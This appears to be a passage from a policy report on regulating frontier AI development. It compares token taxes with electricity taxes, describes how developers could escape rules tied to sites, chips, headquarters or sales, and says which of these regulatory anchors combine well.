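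A company cannot avoid a token tax by moving its data center. A 100 MW site running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so an electricity tax of $5 per megawatt-hour would raise about $4.4 million a year. The country would lose all of it if the site moved abroad. A 10 percent token tax would raise the same amount from $44 million of sales, wherever the chips were. American states made a similar change when they began taxing companies by their sales. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to seek the jurisdiction with the lowest rate and to move computation offshore.

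Under a token tax, developers could understate their token counts, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check them in up to three stages. The provider would first estimate the tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would examine the model's internal workings. The check is less independent when one company, such as Google, both develops the model and owns the data center. Irwin and colleagues list people running models on their own computers as an unsolved problem, and they discuss the risk that the leading AI countries would veto the tax.

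The tax would do little for safety directly, because it would not reveal how a developer trained a model or whether thieves could copy it. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes could fund AI regulators, who are often short of money and expertise. The US Senate can also pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

A country could use the same anchor more forcefully by banning the sale of untested models. This works best in large markets. Suppose a developer sells $20 million a year in a small country and makes $4 million in profit. A 10 percent tax on sales would cost it at most $2 million, so it would stay. If the country required its own tests at a cost of $5 million a year, the developer would leave. Small countries could avoid this by accepting one another's tests, or those of a larger country.

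### Which combinations work

Combining two anchors helps if a developer that escapes one is still subject to the other. Grid and land conditions in the same country make a weak pair. Land permits cover sites with their own power plants, which grid conditions can miss, but a developer that moves abroad escapes both.

| What the developer does | What it escapes | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
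| Builds its own power plant | Grid conditions | Land and air permits, chip controls |
| Splits training among small sites | Site thresholds | A count of all its chips, developer rules |
| Trains on rented chips abroad | Conditions on sites at home | Developer rules, reports by cloud providers |
| Moves its headquarters | Developer rules | Chip controls, sales rules, the host of its data center |
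| Trains in a country with no AI rules | Site conditions | Sales rules, chip export controls |

Developer rules and site conditions complement each other best, because developer rules still apply when a company operates abroad and site conditions give inspectors access to the data center. The Saudi draft law, which could let European rules apply inside a Saudi data center, is one way to combine them.

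Those two anchors both fail if neither the developer's home government nor its host government wants to regulate. Sales rules are then the best backup, because any large market can impose them without permission from either. They would still come too late to stop a theft during training. Chip controls could prevent the training, but the few countries able to impose them include the United States, which is home to most developers.

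None of the five anchors helps much once a small group has a dangerous model's weights, so security before then matters a great deal. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is roughly the level needed to keep out criminal gangs. Inspectors at the site could check for this level of security before a training run began.
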